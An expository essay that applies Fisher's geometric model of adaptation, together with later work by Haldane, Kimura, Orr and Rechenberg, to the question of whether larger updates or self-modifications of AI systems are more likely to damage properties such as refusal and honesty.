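# Step size in self-modification and the risk of breaking a complex system

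## What a step is, and how Fisher modelled a system with many parts

Anyone who alters a system with many parts has to decide how much to change at once. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher used geometry to argue that very small random changes improve a well-adapted organism about as often as they harm it, while large random changes almost always do harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice because they retrain the same systems repeatedly, and some AI systems now modify themselves. If Fisher's argument carries over, a large update to an AI system is disproportionately likely to damage properties that people need it to keep, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests.

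Nobody appears to have published a direct application of Fisher's model to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Whether the model applies there still has to be tested, and it helps to understand the original first.

Fisher's illustration was a microscope. Suppose it is almost in focus and has dozens of knobs. Some slide the lenses, others tilt them, and a few change the curvature or polish of the glass. Someone turns all the knobs at random. If every turn is much finer than the finest adjustment a maker or user would make on purpose, the picture is about as likely to get sharper as blurrier. If the turns are large, the picture will almost certainly get worse. When a knob is slightly too far to the left, a tiny turn to the right improves the setting, but a big one overshoots and leaves it further off than before. With dozens of knobs, big random turns do this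 to most of them at once.

### A point, an optimum and a jump

The microscope stands for an organism and the knobs for its *traits*, the features that offspring can inherit. A *mutation* is a heritable change, usually in the genes, but Fisher's model considers only its effect on the traits. In *Towards a standard model for teaching the process of biological evolution*, DuBose and Morran (2026) give the example of a finch with a 9 mm beak that has a chick whose beak, because of a mutation, is 9.5 mm long. *Fitness* means success in reproducing, and the *optimum* is the combination of traits with the highest fitness. One mutation often alters several traits, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. This is why a change that improves one trait can make another worse.

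The model can be drawn geometrically by giving each trait its own axis. Beak length and beak width make a plane, and n traits make a space of n dimensions, where distance works the same way. The organism is one point in this space and the optimum is another. The distance between them, z, measures how badly adapted the organism is. (Fisher's own symbol, d, stands for twice this distance.) Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives an axis only to independent traits, so beak length and width would share one if they always rose and fell together. The number of axes, n, can therefore be much smaller than the number of parts.

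Fitness falls as z grows. A common choice is the curve e^(−z²/2), on which an organism at distance 1 has 61% of the maximum fitness and an organism at distance 3 has about 1%. The chance that a change helps is the same for any curve on which fitness always falls with distance.

A mutation is then a jump of length r in a random direction, and r is the *step size*. The organism lies on the surface of a sphere centred on the optimum. A mutation improves the organism if it lands inside the sphere and makes it worse if it lands outside.

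Suppose the organism is at distance 5 from the optimum. If it jumps by 2, it ends up at distance 3 by going straight towards the optimum, 7 by going straight away, and √29, or about 5.4, by going exactly sideways. If it jumps by 6, going sideways takes it to distance 7.8, while going straight towards the optimum still helps, although it overshoots by 1. Once the jump reaches 10, no direction helps. The sideways case matters most because, in a space of many dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to the line through the organism and the optimum. Fisher worked out the chance of improvement, which for large n depends on a single number, the *standardised step* x = r√n/(2z).

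Tenaillon remarks that Fisher's description took up at most a page and that biologists seldom used the model before the 1990s. The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, list two of them, that there is a single best combination of traits and that a given mutation moves an organism by the same amount in the same direction wherever the organism starts. The standard version also assumes that mutations have no preferred direction and that every mutation affects every trait. None of these assumptions is obviously true of an AI system, and much of the disagreement about applying the model to AI is about which of them fail and how badly.

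### What changes when an AI system changes

The systems discussed here are mostly *language models*, the kind of program behind a chatbot. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. The *gradient* is a list of how much the model's error would grow or shrink, for each weight, if that weight rose slightly. A training step nudges all the weights at once in the direction that lowers the error fastest. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a narrower set of data.

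Unlike Fisher's jump, a training step therefore has an aim, but only to reduce the error that the training measures. For a property that the training data don't cover, the same step may be little better than random, which is the main reason to think Fisher's argument could apply at all. Training does have side effects. In *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), fine-tuning a small language model to imitate worked answers in mathematics sharply lowered its scores on unrelated tests, even when the gains in mathematics were modest. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, did far less damage for the same gain.

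An *alignment-relevant property* is a behaviour whose loss would make a system unsafe. Refusal is the easiest to study, because a researcher can send a model several hundred harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Honest reporting matters at least as much but is harder to score.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for the next round. This definition covers several kinds of self-modification because it leaves open what the system modifies, and that choice matters a great deal for step size.

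A system that changes its own weights usually does so indirectly, by choosing training data or settings and letting gradient descent compute the changes. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) instead had a model with 27 billion weights write programs that altered its weights directly, without a gradient, with the goal of solving more mathematics problems. They limited step size by capping the norm of each edit at a tenth of the norm of the weight matrix it altered, and they kept an edit only if it raised the score on 500 problems hidden from the model. Over five rounds, four of which produced an edit that was kept, accuracy on a separate test rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments, in which another 27-billion-weight model gained 6.6 percentage points from its best edit, while a related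 9-billion-weight model reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

A system can also edit its code without changing its weights. An AI *agent* consists of a language model plus ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a capable agent can rewrite that software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, evolves coding agents this way. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined its public logs and found that a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. This looks very much like pleiotropy, though some of the change is noise because each agent was tested only once.

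A system can also design a successor from scratch. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced AIs may produce descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. The paper therefore models AI evolution as a one-way path through a branching tree of possible programs, rather than as a random walk of mutations.

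### Three rulers for a step

For a finch, r is a distance between sets of traits, but for an AI system it could be defined in at least three ways, which can give very different values.

The simplest measure of a step's size is its *length in weight space*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. Researchers often express it as a fraction of the length of the original weight vector, as in Zhang and Li's limit of a tenth. Anyone with access to the weights can compute it exactly, but it doesn't show what the altered weights do.

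*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures the change in behaviour instead, by comparing the model's output probabilities before and after. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, write out the case with only two possible outcomes. If the probability of one outcome was p and is now f, then

KL = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the difference.

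A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how much these two measures can differ. The model computes a score s = 10a + 0.1b for a harmful request and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the start, a = 0.4 and b = 6, so s = 4.6 and the model refuses 99% of the time. Two engineers each make an update of length 0.5.

| Update | Length | Score s | Chance of refusal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
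| None | 0 | 4.60 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Lower b by 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.55 | 98.95% | 0.00001 |
| Lower a by 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 40.1% | 0.85 |

The two changes are the same length, but the change to a wrecks the safeguard, while no user would notice the change to b. The KL divergence is nearly 70,000 times as large for a as for b. This toy example exaggerates the difference, and only experiments can show by how much. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which the safety behaviour of real models is similarly sensitive to a few directions in weight space and barely affected by the rest. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), the one edit that an agent kept altered a single layer along a single direction, but it shifted how the agent opened its replies, which affected every later step of a task.

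Researchers have to compute KL divergence on a particular set of prompts, so it won't detect an update that changes only the answers to other prompts. Its record as a predictor of forgetting is also mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models, while the size of the weight change showed no consistent relation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that on one of two data sets a larger divergence often went with less forgetting, though each correlation is based on only six training runs.

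The natural way to measure a step in code is to count the *number of edits*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with an "edit script", a finite list of patches that each replace a string of symbols at a given place with a new one. Patches and symbols are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to consequences, since changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign can reverse what a program does, while adding a thousand lines of comments has no effect on it.

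Counting changes can mislead with weights too. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of their 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which it could solve almost nothing. Few weights changed, but the step was huge when measured by length, so Fisher would have expected the damage. The noise was 200 times as strong as the usual spread of the matrix's values, which made it as long, in weight space, as an ordinary matrix of 320,000 rows (8 × 200²), far more than the real one has.

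### Four positions

The question is whether the size of a change to an AI system, by any of these measures, predicts damage to its alignment-relevant properties, and so whether limiting size would protect them. On the most direct reading of Fisher, larger steps are more likely to do harm. A correction that biologists later made to Fisher suggests that medium-sized steps do the most good, because tiny improvements are common but achieve little. On a third view, direction matters more than size, as it did for the two engineers, so a short step can do far more damage than a long one. A fourth view is that redesign has no meaningful size, because a successor written from scratch did not move from its parent through any fixed space of traits.

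## The case that larger changes are more likely to do harm

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher defined an organism as adapted to its surroundings only to the extent that one can imagine slightly different organisms that would do worse there. Simple examples such as the giraffe's neck make adaptation look less demanding than it is, because they seem to involve only one match between an animal and its surroundings. An eye has to match in many respects at once, and a change that upsets any of them can spoil it. Fisher used a geometric model to calculate how likely a change is to improve adaptation.

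### Three traits

Let θ be the angle between an organism's jump, of length r, and the straight line to the optimum, at distance z. By the law of cosines, the organism's new squared distance from the optimum is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r².

The jump helps if this is less than z², which happens when cos θ is greater than r/(2z). *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) gives the same condition in words: the share of a mutation that points towards the optimum must exceed the mutation's total size divided by twice the distance to the optimum. A longer jump therefore has to point more directly at the optimum. From distance 5, a jump of 2 helps if it points within 78 degrees of the optimum, but a jump of 6 has to point within 53 degrees.

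How often a random jump meets this condition depends on the number of traits. With three, the possible landing places form the surface of a ball around the organism, and the good ones form a cap on the side facing the optimum. The area of such a cap is proportional to its height, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. (If you cut an orange into slices of equal thickness, every slice has the same amount of peel.) This means that cos θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the chance that it exceeds r/(2z) is

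P = ½(1 − r/(2z)) = ½(1 − r/d),

where d = 2z is the sphere's diameter. The chance starts at one half for a vanishingly small jump and falls in a straight line to zero when r reaches d. From distance 5 it is 40% for a jump of 2 and 20% for a jump of 6.

A set of online notes, *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), gives ½(1 − 3r/(4d)) instead, because it compares the volumes of solid balls. Fisher's formula is correct, because a jump of fixed length always ends on the surface of a ball with that radius, never inside it. The volume formula also gives a jump as long as the diameter a one-in-eight chance of helping, although no jump of that length can help.

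With only three traits, the argument is fairly weak, because a jump one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum still helps 45% of the time. Fisher thought three traits were too few to describe even a single organ, and the argument gets stronger as more are added.

### A hundred traits

A jump helps only if cos θ exceeds r/(2z), however many traits there are, but large values of cos θ become rarer as the number of traits grows. A random direction in n dimensions is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. No trait is favored, so each square averages 1/n. If one axis points straight at the optimum, cos θ is the number on that axis. It averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√n. With 100 traits the typical size is 0.1, and about two thirds of random directions lie within 6 degrees of perpendicular to the line to the optimum.

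*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) reports that the mutations natural selection keeps point towards the optimum when there are few traits, but that as the number of traits grows, even these successful mutations approach a right angle to that direction, so they move the organism mostly sideways.

The values of cos θ also follow a bell curve. The usual way to pick a random direction is to draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide each by the length of the vector they form. That length is the square root of the sum of their squares, which average 1, so for large n it is nearly always close to √n. Each number in the result, including cos θ, is therefore close to a normal number divided by √n, and has variance 1/n. Simulations in the 2021 notes show a very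 good fit from about ten dimensions upwards.

Multiplying both sides of the condition by √n shows that a jump helps when a standard normal number exceeds r√n/(2z), which is the standardised step x. The chance of improvement is therefore

P = 1 − Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model*, point out what follows for large n: a mutation has a real chance of helping only if its size is around z/√n, which is far smaller than the distance to the optimum.

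Fisher called a step with x = 1 the standard magnitude of change. For an organism with 100 traits at distance 1, this step has size 0.2. The table gives the results for this organism at five step sizes, with the three-trait formula for comparison.

| Step r | x (100 traits) | Chance of improvement, 3 traits | Chance of improvement, 100 traits | Ground lost per unit gained, 100 traits | Average rise in squared distance |
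|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 49.5% | 46% | 1.28 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 31% | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 45% | 16% | 13 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 40% | 2.3% | 236 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 35% | 0.1% | 7,852 | 0.36 |

The figures for ground lost and gained come from Fisher. He imagined one agency that accumulates every improving change and another that accumulates every damaging one, and asked how much faster the destructive agency would work. The answer is the total distance lost to damaging changes divided by the total distance gained from improving ones. Even when changes are a tenth of the standard magnitude, the destructive agency works 28% faster.

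### Rarer gains and larger losses

"Disproportionate" can mean two things here, and the first concerns how often a change helps. From the smallest step in the table to the largest, r grows 30-fold and the chance of improvement falls about 340-fold, while the chance of harm rises only from 54% to 99.9%. Taken literally, "larger changes are more likely to do harm" is a rather weak claim, because even the tiniest random change does harm about half the time.

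The claim can also mean that larger changes do more damage on average. The new squared distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r², and cos θ averages zero, so the average is z² + r². A random step therefore adds r² to the squared distance on average, whatever the number of traits and wherever the organism starts, and doubling the step quadruples the expected harm. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) has the same result in terms of performance. If performance is minus half the squared distance, a random step of size m lowers it by m²/2 on average.

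The chance of harm and the average damage can give very different impressions of the same change. A step of 0.02 does harm more often than not, but it raises the average squared distance only from 1 to 1.0004. Beyond a step of 0.6, the chance of harm can hardly rise further, while the average damage keeps growing with the square of the step.

Unlike the chance of improvement, the average damage to fitness depends on how fitness falls with distance from the optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* describes this relationship with an exponent k. When k is 2, fitness declines gradually with the squared distance. When k is larger, fitness stays high near the optimum and then drops steeply. For an organism at the optimum, doubling a step multiplies the loss in log fitness by 2^k, which is 4 when k is 2 and 64 when k is 6. When k is large, someone who tried only small steps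 would see almost no damage and could badly underestimate the damage from a step a few times larger.

### A system with nothing left to gain

Fisher's standard magnitude shrinks as an organism gets better adapted, so a random change of the same size becomes less likely to help. With 100 traits, a change of size 0.1 has a 31% chance of helping when the organism is at distance 1 from the optimum, 16% at distance 0.5 and 2.3% at distance 0.25.

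At the optimum, every jump of length r ends at distance r, so no jump can help. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) describes the same limit, in which all mutations are neutral or harmful because the population sits at the optimum and every mutation affects every trait. Step size then affects how much harm a random change does, but not whether it does harm. Elsewhere, a random jump increases the squared distance from the optimum by r² on average, but at the optimum every jump increases it by exactly r². *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* uses a relation of this form, in which the strength of selection against a mutation grows with the square of the mutation's size.

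This case applies to a property that an AI system already has. If a language model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, no update can improve its refusals, but developers will still update it to make it better at something else. Fisher's model allows a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose that 5 of a system's 100 traits concern safety and are exactly right, while the other 95 could be improved. On average, 5% of a random jump's squared length falls on the safety traits. A jump of 0.4 therefore moves them an average squared distance of 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 from their optimum, and a jump of 0.8 does four times as much damage. The jump may still improve the system overall, so a single overall score could rise while safety got worse.

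That calculation follows from the model, not from evidence about any AI system. It also holds only if the update is no better than random for the five safety traits.

A system can stop being optimal without changing. Fisher noted that the moving point in the diagram could represent the environment as well as the organism, because only the distance between them matters. He expected most species to face this kind of steady deterioration as climates changed and their enemies evolved. Similarly, an unmodified chatbot becomes less well suited to its environment when users invent a new kind of harmful request.

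Fisher cited as evidence the large mutations that geneticists had seen by 1930. He believed that all of them were either plainly pathological (most often lethal) or very probably harmful in the wild. This fits his geometric argument but hardly tests it, because almost any theory in which organisms are well adapted would predict the same.

### What the argument assumes

Both results depend on the change having a random direction, because that makes cos θ average zero. If a change is aimed at a particular outcome, the results may not hold for that outcome. The other assumptions matter to varying degrees.

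Fisher's model has a single optimum. In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a reason to doubt that there is only one, using data on the lifespans of fruit flies. Ordinary males lived 38.1 days on average. Males with a gene for purple eyes lived 27.4 days and males with a gene for arc-shaped wings 25.2, but males with both genes lived 36.0. Adding a third gene, speck, raised the average to 38.4. Haldane thought it quite possible that some combination of the known genes would beat the wild type, even though most of them are harmful individually. If so, a breeder who judged each small change separately would never find it. A large change that altered several genes at once might produce it, although a random one would be very unlikely to.

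Fisher's model also assumes that the optimum stays still. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that more complex organisms adapt in smaller steps than simpler ones when the optimum is fixed, but in larger steps when it keeps moving.

The result depends less than one might expect on the assumption that every change affects every trait. If a jump of length r alters only one trait, its cosine is, apart from sign, that trait's share of the organism's displacement from the optimum. If that displacement is distributed randomly across the traits, the share again has a typical size of 1/√n. Averaged over traits, the chance of improvement is the same 1 − Φ(x), and the average rise in squared distance is still r².

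*Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) uses a version of the model without pleiotropy to reverse Fisher's argument, inferring the size of mutations from how rarely they help. If all sizes of mutation up to the largest that could help were equally common, about 10% of mutations would be improvements, even with 10,000 dimensions. The paper calls this figure unrealistically high and concludes that the typical mutation must be larger, on Fisher's scale, than the largest that could help.

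Pleiotropy does affect how r depends on n. Hwang and colleagues adopt a version in which a mutation shifts every trait by a typical amount σ, so each extra trait makes the whole jump longer. Then r = σ√n, and x grows in proportion to n instead of √n. They consider this better supported than Fisher's version, in which the jump's length doesn't depend on the number of traits. If they are right, complexity is even more harmful than Fisher calculated, provided n is large.

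Finally, Fisher worked out the odds for a change of a given size, but *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that he did not discuss how often each size occurs. His argument therefore compares individual changes and can't show which sizes cause most of the total damage or, as the geneticist Motoo Kimura later made clear, which bring most of the progress.

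### Haldane's ellipse

Haldane also objected that traits do not contribute to fitness equally and independently. An eye that is unusually long from back to front is short-sighted. A flatter cornea would correct the focus, so the two changes together may do little harm, while a more curved cornea would make the short-sightedness worse. On a graph of eye length against corneal curvature, the points of equal fitness therefore form an ellipse around the optimum, not the circle that Fisher assumed. Haldane accepted that a clever choice of traits could turn the ellipse back into a circle but thought the traits would be very artificial. But he did not reject Fisher's conclusion, and he called evolution by small steps "sure but slow".

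Waxman and Welch (2005), in *Fisher's Microscope and Haldane's Ellipse*, showed that Fisher's model can accommodate the objection if the strength of selection varies between traits. Rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse gives new traits that each affect fitness independently, although some matter much more than others. For the eye, one new axis would measure roughly how far the image is out of focus, and the other how far length and curvature have changed in harmony. *Coadapted genomes and selection on hybrids* uses this method to define a "breakdown score", the sum of λᵢzᵢ² over all traits, where zᵢ is a trait's distance from its best value and λᵢ is the strength of selection on it. The unequal strengths have to stay in the formula because squashing the ellipse into a circle would make a random direction no longer random, which rotating the axes does not do.

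When the strengths are unequal, a random step of size r raises the breakdown score on average by r² times the mean λ. Doubling the step therefore still quadruples the expected harm, so Haldane's objection does not weaken this part of Fisher's case.

The chance of improvement is less robust. Waxman and Welch needed only one more quantity, describing the organism before it adapts, and found that unequal selection can favour larger or smaller mutations than Fisher's original model does. A made-up example shows how the starting point can matter. Suppose an organism is at distance 1 from its optimum, and 50 of its 100 traits count three times as much as the other 50. If all traits counted equally, a random step of 0.2 would help 16% of the time. If all the organism's faults are in the important traits, the chance rises to about 25%, because it has a lot to gain. If they are all in the unimportant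 traits, the chance falls to about 2%, because nearly everything that matters is already right.

A well-trained language model may be closer to the second of those cases. If its safety behaviour is good and its remaining faults are minor, such as a clumsy prose style, a random change could break much more than it could improve.

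## The case that medium-sized changes do most of the useful work

Fisher's geometry gives only the chance that a change of a given size is an improvement. A tiny improvement helps very little, and a population can easily lose it by accident. But Fisher took the geometry to mean that evolution builds adaptations out of very small changes, and biologists cited his argument for decades.

### How a good mutation dies out

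A new mutation starts in one individual, which may die without offspring by chance. If individuals leave one offspring on average and the number varies purely by chance, about 36.8% leave none. A mutation that raises the average to 1.01 lowers this risk only to 36.4%, and its few copies face much the same risk in the next generation. The mutation is safe only once it has many copies. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a helpful mutation spreads through a population with a probability of about 2s, where s is its fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore dies out about 98% of the time.

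That figure holds for a population of constant size. Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions*, use a more general formula, 2((1 + s)R − 1), where R is the factor by which the population grows each generation. The same mutation has a 4% chance of spreading in a population that grows by 1% a generation, and almost no chance in one that shrinks by 1% a generation.

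In 1983 Kimura pointed out that Fisher's conclusion changes once survival is taken into account, because small mutations are more likely to be improvements but large improvements are more likely to survive. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* gives the formula Kimura used. The rate at which mutations of size x spread is proportional to m(x) × P(x) × 2x, where m(x) is how often such mutations occur, P(x) is Fisher's chance of improvement, and 2x stands for the chance of surviving. If all sizes are equally common, the product is close to zero for the tiniest mutations, peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls. Mutations of Fisher's standard magnitude, x = 1, spread more than three times as often as those with x = 0.1.

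### The most productive step

Kimura counted the mutations that spread but not the ground each one gained. The geneticist H. Allen Orr added this in 2000, and *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* goes through the derivation. For a given size of mutation,

rate of adaptation = chance of improvement × chance of spreading × distance gained.

When the number of traits, n, is large, a random jump brings the organism closer to the optimum by about (2zx/n)(y − x), where y is a standard normal variable that depends on the jump's direction. The jump helps only if y is greater than x, which is Fisher's condition.

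An improvement with fitness advantage s has a 2s chance of spreading. On the fitness curve e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the optimum, s is roughly z times the distance gained. An improvement that gains twice as much distance is therefore about twice as likely to spread and makes twice as much progress if it does, so its expected contribution is about four times as large.

Averaging over all directions gives a rate proportional to

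x²[(1 + x²)(1 − Φ(x)) − xφ(x)],

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. This is largest when

(1 + 2x²)(1 − Φ(x)) = 2xφ(x).

The solution is x ≈ 0.93 (the notes round it to 0.95), and at that size only about 18% of mutations are improvements.

For an organism with 100 traits at distance 1 from the optimum, adaptation is fastest with steps of about 0.19. An average improvement of that size brings the organism 0.01 closer to the optimum, which raises fitness by about 1%, so it spreads about 2% of the time. Counting mutations that aren't improvements, about one in 280 spreads. With steps of 0.02, improvements are much more common, but an average one brings the organism only 0.0015 closer, and adaptation is about 6% as fast.

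Even with Kimura and Orr's corrections to Fisher, the best step is medium-sized only on Fisher's standardised scale. In a complex system, it is still short compared with the distance to the optimum. Its length is about 1.85z/√n, where z is that distance and n is the number of traits. That is 19% of the distance for 100 traits and less than 2% for 10,000.

### The whole walk

The best step is proportional to z, the organism's distance from the optimum, so it shrinks as the organism gets closer. A population adapting to a new environment should therefore take its largest steps first. In *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr (2002) reports that the average step size falls by a nearly constant proportion with each step.

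In *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, Orr (1999) simulated whole walks to measure the size of every successful mutation from start to finish. The simulated organisms had 25 traits and started at distance 1. In one set of runs, the sizes of new mutations followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so small ones were the most common. Orr stopped the walks after 75%, 90% or 95% of the distance and collected more than 12,000 successful mutations from 200 to 500 walks. In another set, small mutations were even more common relative to large ones, and Orr collected more than 16,000 successful mutations from 250 to 750 walks.

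In every case the sizes of the successful mutations were close to exponentially distributed, even when new mutations of all sizes were equally common. In an exponential distribution, about 5% of the values are more than three times the mean, and the largest fifth make up just over half the total. So although most successful mutations were small, a minority of larger ones accounted for much of the total change.

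The result holds under two conditions, which Orr thought real organisms usually meet. Small mutations must be more common than large ones, or at least follow a similarly simple rule, and the average mutation must be small compared with the starting distance. Geneticists usually can't measure a mutation's total effect on an organism, only its effect on one trait, so Orr also tracked single traits over 1,000 walks. The pattern was rougher for single traits but still recognisable.

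Orr had reason to doubt that evolution works only by tiny steps. The large differences between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte, involve as few as five regions of the genome. At least three orders of insects have become resistant to the same class of insecticide through the same substitution in the same gene. But people drove both changes, by breeding plants and spraying fields. Large effects are also much easier to detect than small ones, so a list of known cases will exaggerate the importance of large effects.

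*When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* (Milligan, Hayward and Sella, 2025) gives a more basic reason for caution. Orr's model has populations adapt through one new mutation at a time, but a real population already contains many variants, of which more than 100,000 may affect human height. If the best height suddenly changed, tiny changes in how common these variants are could move the population most of the way to the new optimum before any variant of large effect could spread. In the model, selection then removes the large variants, because they would now cause an overshoot. They take over only if the optimum moves very far or existing variation is scarce. Orr's assumptions fit an engineer who tries one random modification at a time better than they fit human height.

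### An optimum that moves

Orr's exponential pattern also depends on the optimum staying fixed. *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation II* (Kopp and Hermisson, 2009) models a single trait whose optimum, or best value, rises steadily, as it might in a warming climate. If the trait lags behind its optimum by 1, a change of size a helps as long as a is less than 2, and its advantage is proportional to a(2 − a). A change of 1 closes the gap exactly and has about five times the advantage of a change of 0.1, which leaves the trait 0.9 short of the optimum, or of 1.9, which overshoots it by 0.9.

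With a fixed optimum, the gap eventually becomes so small that only tiny changes can help, so many of them occur at the end of the walk. A moving optimum keeps reopening the gap. Kopp and Hermisson found that medium-sized successful changes are then the most common and that both small and large ones are rare, so the sizes generally don't follow an exponential distribution. This makes the case for medium-sized steps stronger than it is in Orr's walks.

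Step size depends on how fast the optimum moves compared with the supply of useful mutations. A population follows a slow-moving optimum closely in small steps, but it falls behind a fast-moving one and takes whatever large improvements turn up. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* extends this to many traits and explains that complex organisms then take larger steps because they wait longer for a helpful mutation while the gap grows. When the optimum moved faster than a certain speed, the simulated populations often went extinct. Large steps also have side effects on other traits, and some later steps go away from the moving optimum because they repair that damage.

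### The engineers' version

In the 1960s the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg began to improve designs by altering them at random, testing each new version and keeping it only if it worked better. This method became known as an *evolution strategy*. To find out how large the alterations should be, he analysed a simple test problem in which performance depends only on the distance to a single best design. This is Fisher's model with design parameters in place of traits.

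Unlike evolution, an engineer doesn't lose small improvements by accident. If every improvement is kept, the chance of spreading drops out of Orr's formula, and the rate of progress is proportional to x[φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))]. The rate is highest at x ≈ 0.61, where about 27% of trials succeed. The table compares the two kinds of selection for a system with 100 traits at distance 1, with each speed given as a percentage of the maximum for that kind of selection.

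| Step r | x | Chance of improvement | Speed, every improvement kept | Speed, natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 46% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 31% | 98% | 69% |
| 0.12 | 0.61 | 27% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.19 | 0.93 | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2.3% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

The peaks are broad. If every improvement is kept, step sizes from about 0.5 to 0.9 work nearly as well as the best one. Even at the best step size, halving the distance to the optimum takes about 340 trials with 100 traits, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of traits.

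An engineer rarely knows z or n, and so can't calculate x. But x determines the share of trials that succeed, and anyone can count successes. Rechenberg also analysed a second test problem, a long narrow corridor, where progress is fastest when about 18% of trials succeed. One fifth lies between 18% and 27%, and this became the *one-fifth success rule*: if more than a fifth of recent trials were improvements, take larger steps, and if fewer were, take smaller ones. On the first problem, following the rule exactly costs only about 7% of the top speed. (Whether a rule of this kind could limit changes to AI systems is a separate question.)

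### Which mutations win

Researchers can watch this process in viruses, which reproduce within hours, and can start many populations from the same ancestor. Christina Burch and Lin Chao did this in 1999 with phi6, a virus that infects bacteria, in an experiment whose design Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*. The ancestor carried harmful mutations from an earlier experiment, so it had room to improve. Burch and Chao let populations grow, took some of the viruses to found the next round, and repeated this many times. The number they took ranged from 10 to 10,000, in seven steps.

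Populations that passed through the larger bottlenecks recovered quickly through mutations of large effect, while those that passed through the smaller ones recovered by accumulating minor improvements. This is probably because large improvements are rare, so a small population seldom produces one. Tenaillon notes that Burch and Chao concluded that small improvements are more numerous, as Fisher would have predicted. The experiment therefore supports both Fisher's prediction and Kimura's view that larger improvements are the ones that spread when both kinds are available.

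It also suggests that the best step size depends on how many candidates compete, as it does in Fisher's model. If an engineer makes a batch of random variants and always takes the best one, the average gain is proportional to x(m − x), where m is the average of the highest y in the batch. The best x is then m/2, which is 0.77 for a batch of 10, 1.25 for 100 and 1.62 for 1,000. A larger batch favors larger, riskier steps because the engineer keeps only the best variant.

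*An empirical test of the mutational landscape model of adaptation*, by Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues, tested a different model of Orr's, published in 2002, which deals with DNA sequences and has no geometry. It assumes that a few possible mutations would be improvements and that each one's chance of being the next to spread is proportional to its advantage. Suppose nine mutations would help, ranked from 1 (the best) to 9. The mutation that spreads next would have rank 1 if the best always spread first, and an average rank of 5 if all nine were equally likely to spread. Orr's formula gives an average rank of 3, halfway between the two.

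Researchers grew 20 populations of a DNA virus from the same ancestor. In each 40-minute round, about 10,000 viruses grew to about 100 million. The researchers stopped after 8 to 16 rounds, once growth had noticeably improved, and sequenced the virus to find the first mutation that had spread. They found nine different beneficial mutations, which raised the growth rate by between 11% and 39%. The four best were the first to spread in 15 of the 20 populations, and the first mutation to spread ranked about fourth on average.

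Mutations with larger advantages tended to win, though less reliably than Orr's formula predicts. The best mutation should have won about six times but won only once. Rokyta and colleagues attribute this to differences in how often each mutation arises. The best one needed a rare kind of change to the DNA, while the two most frequent winners both came from the most common kind. Adjusting for these rates made the data 21 times more likely under the model.

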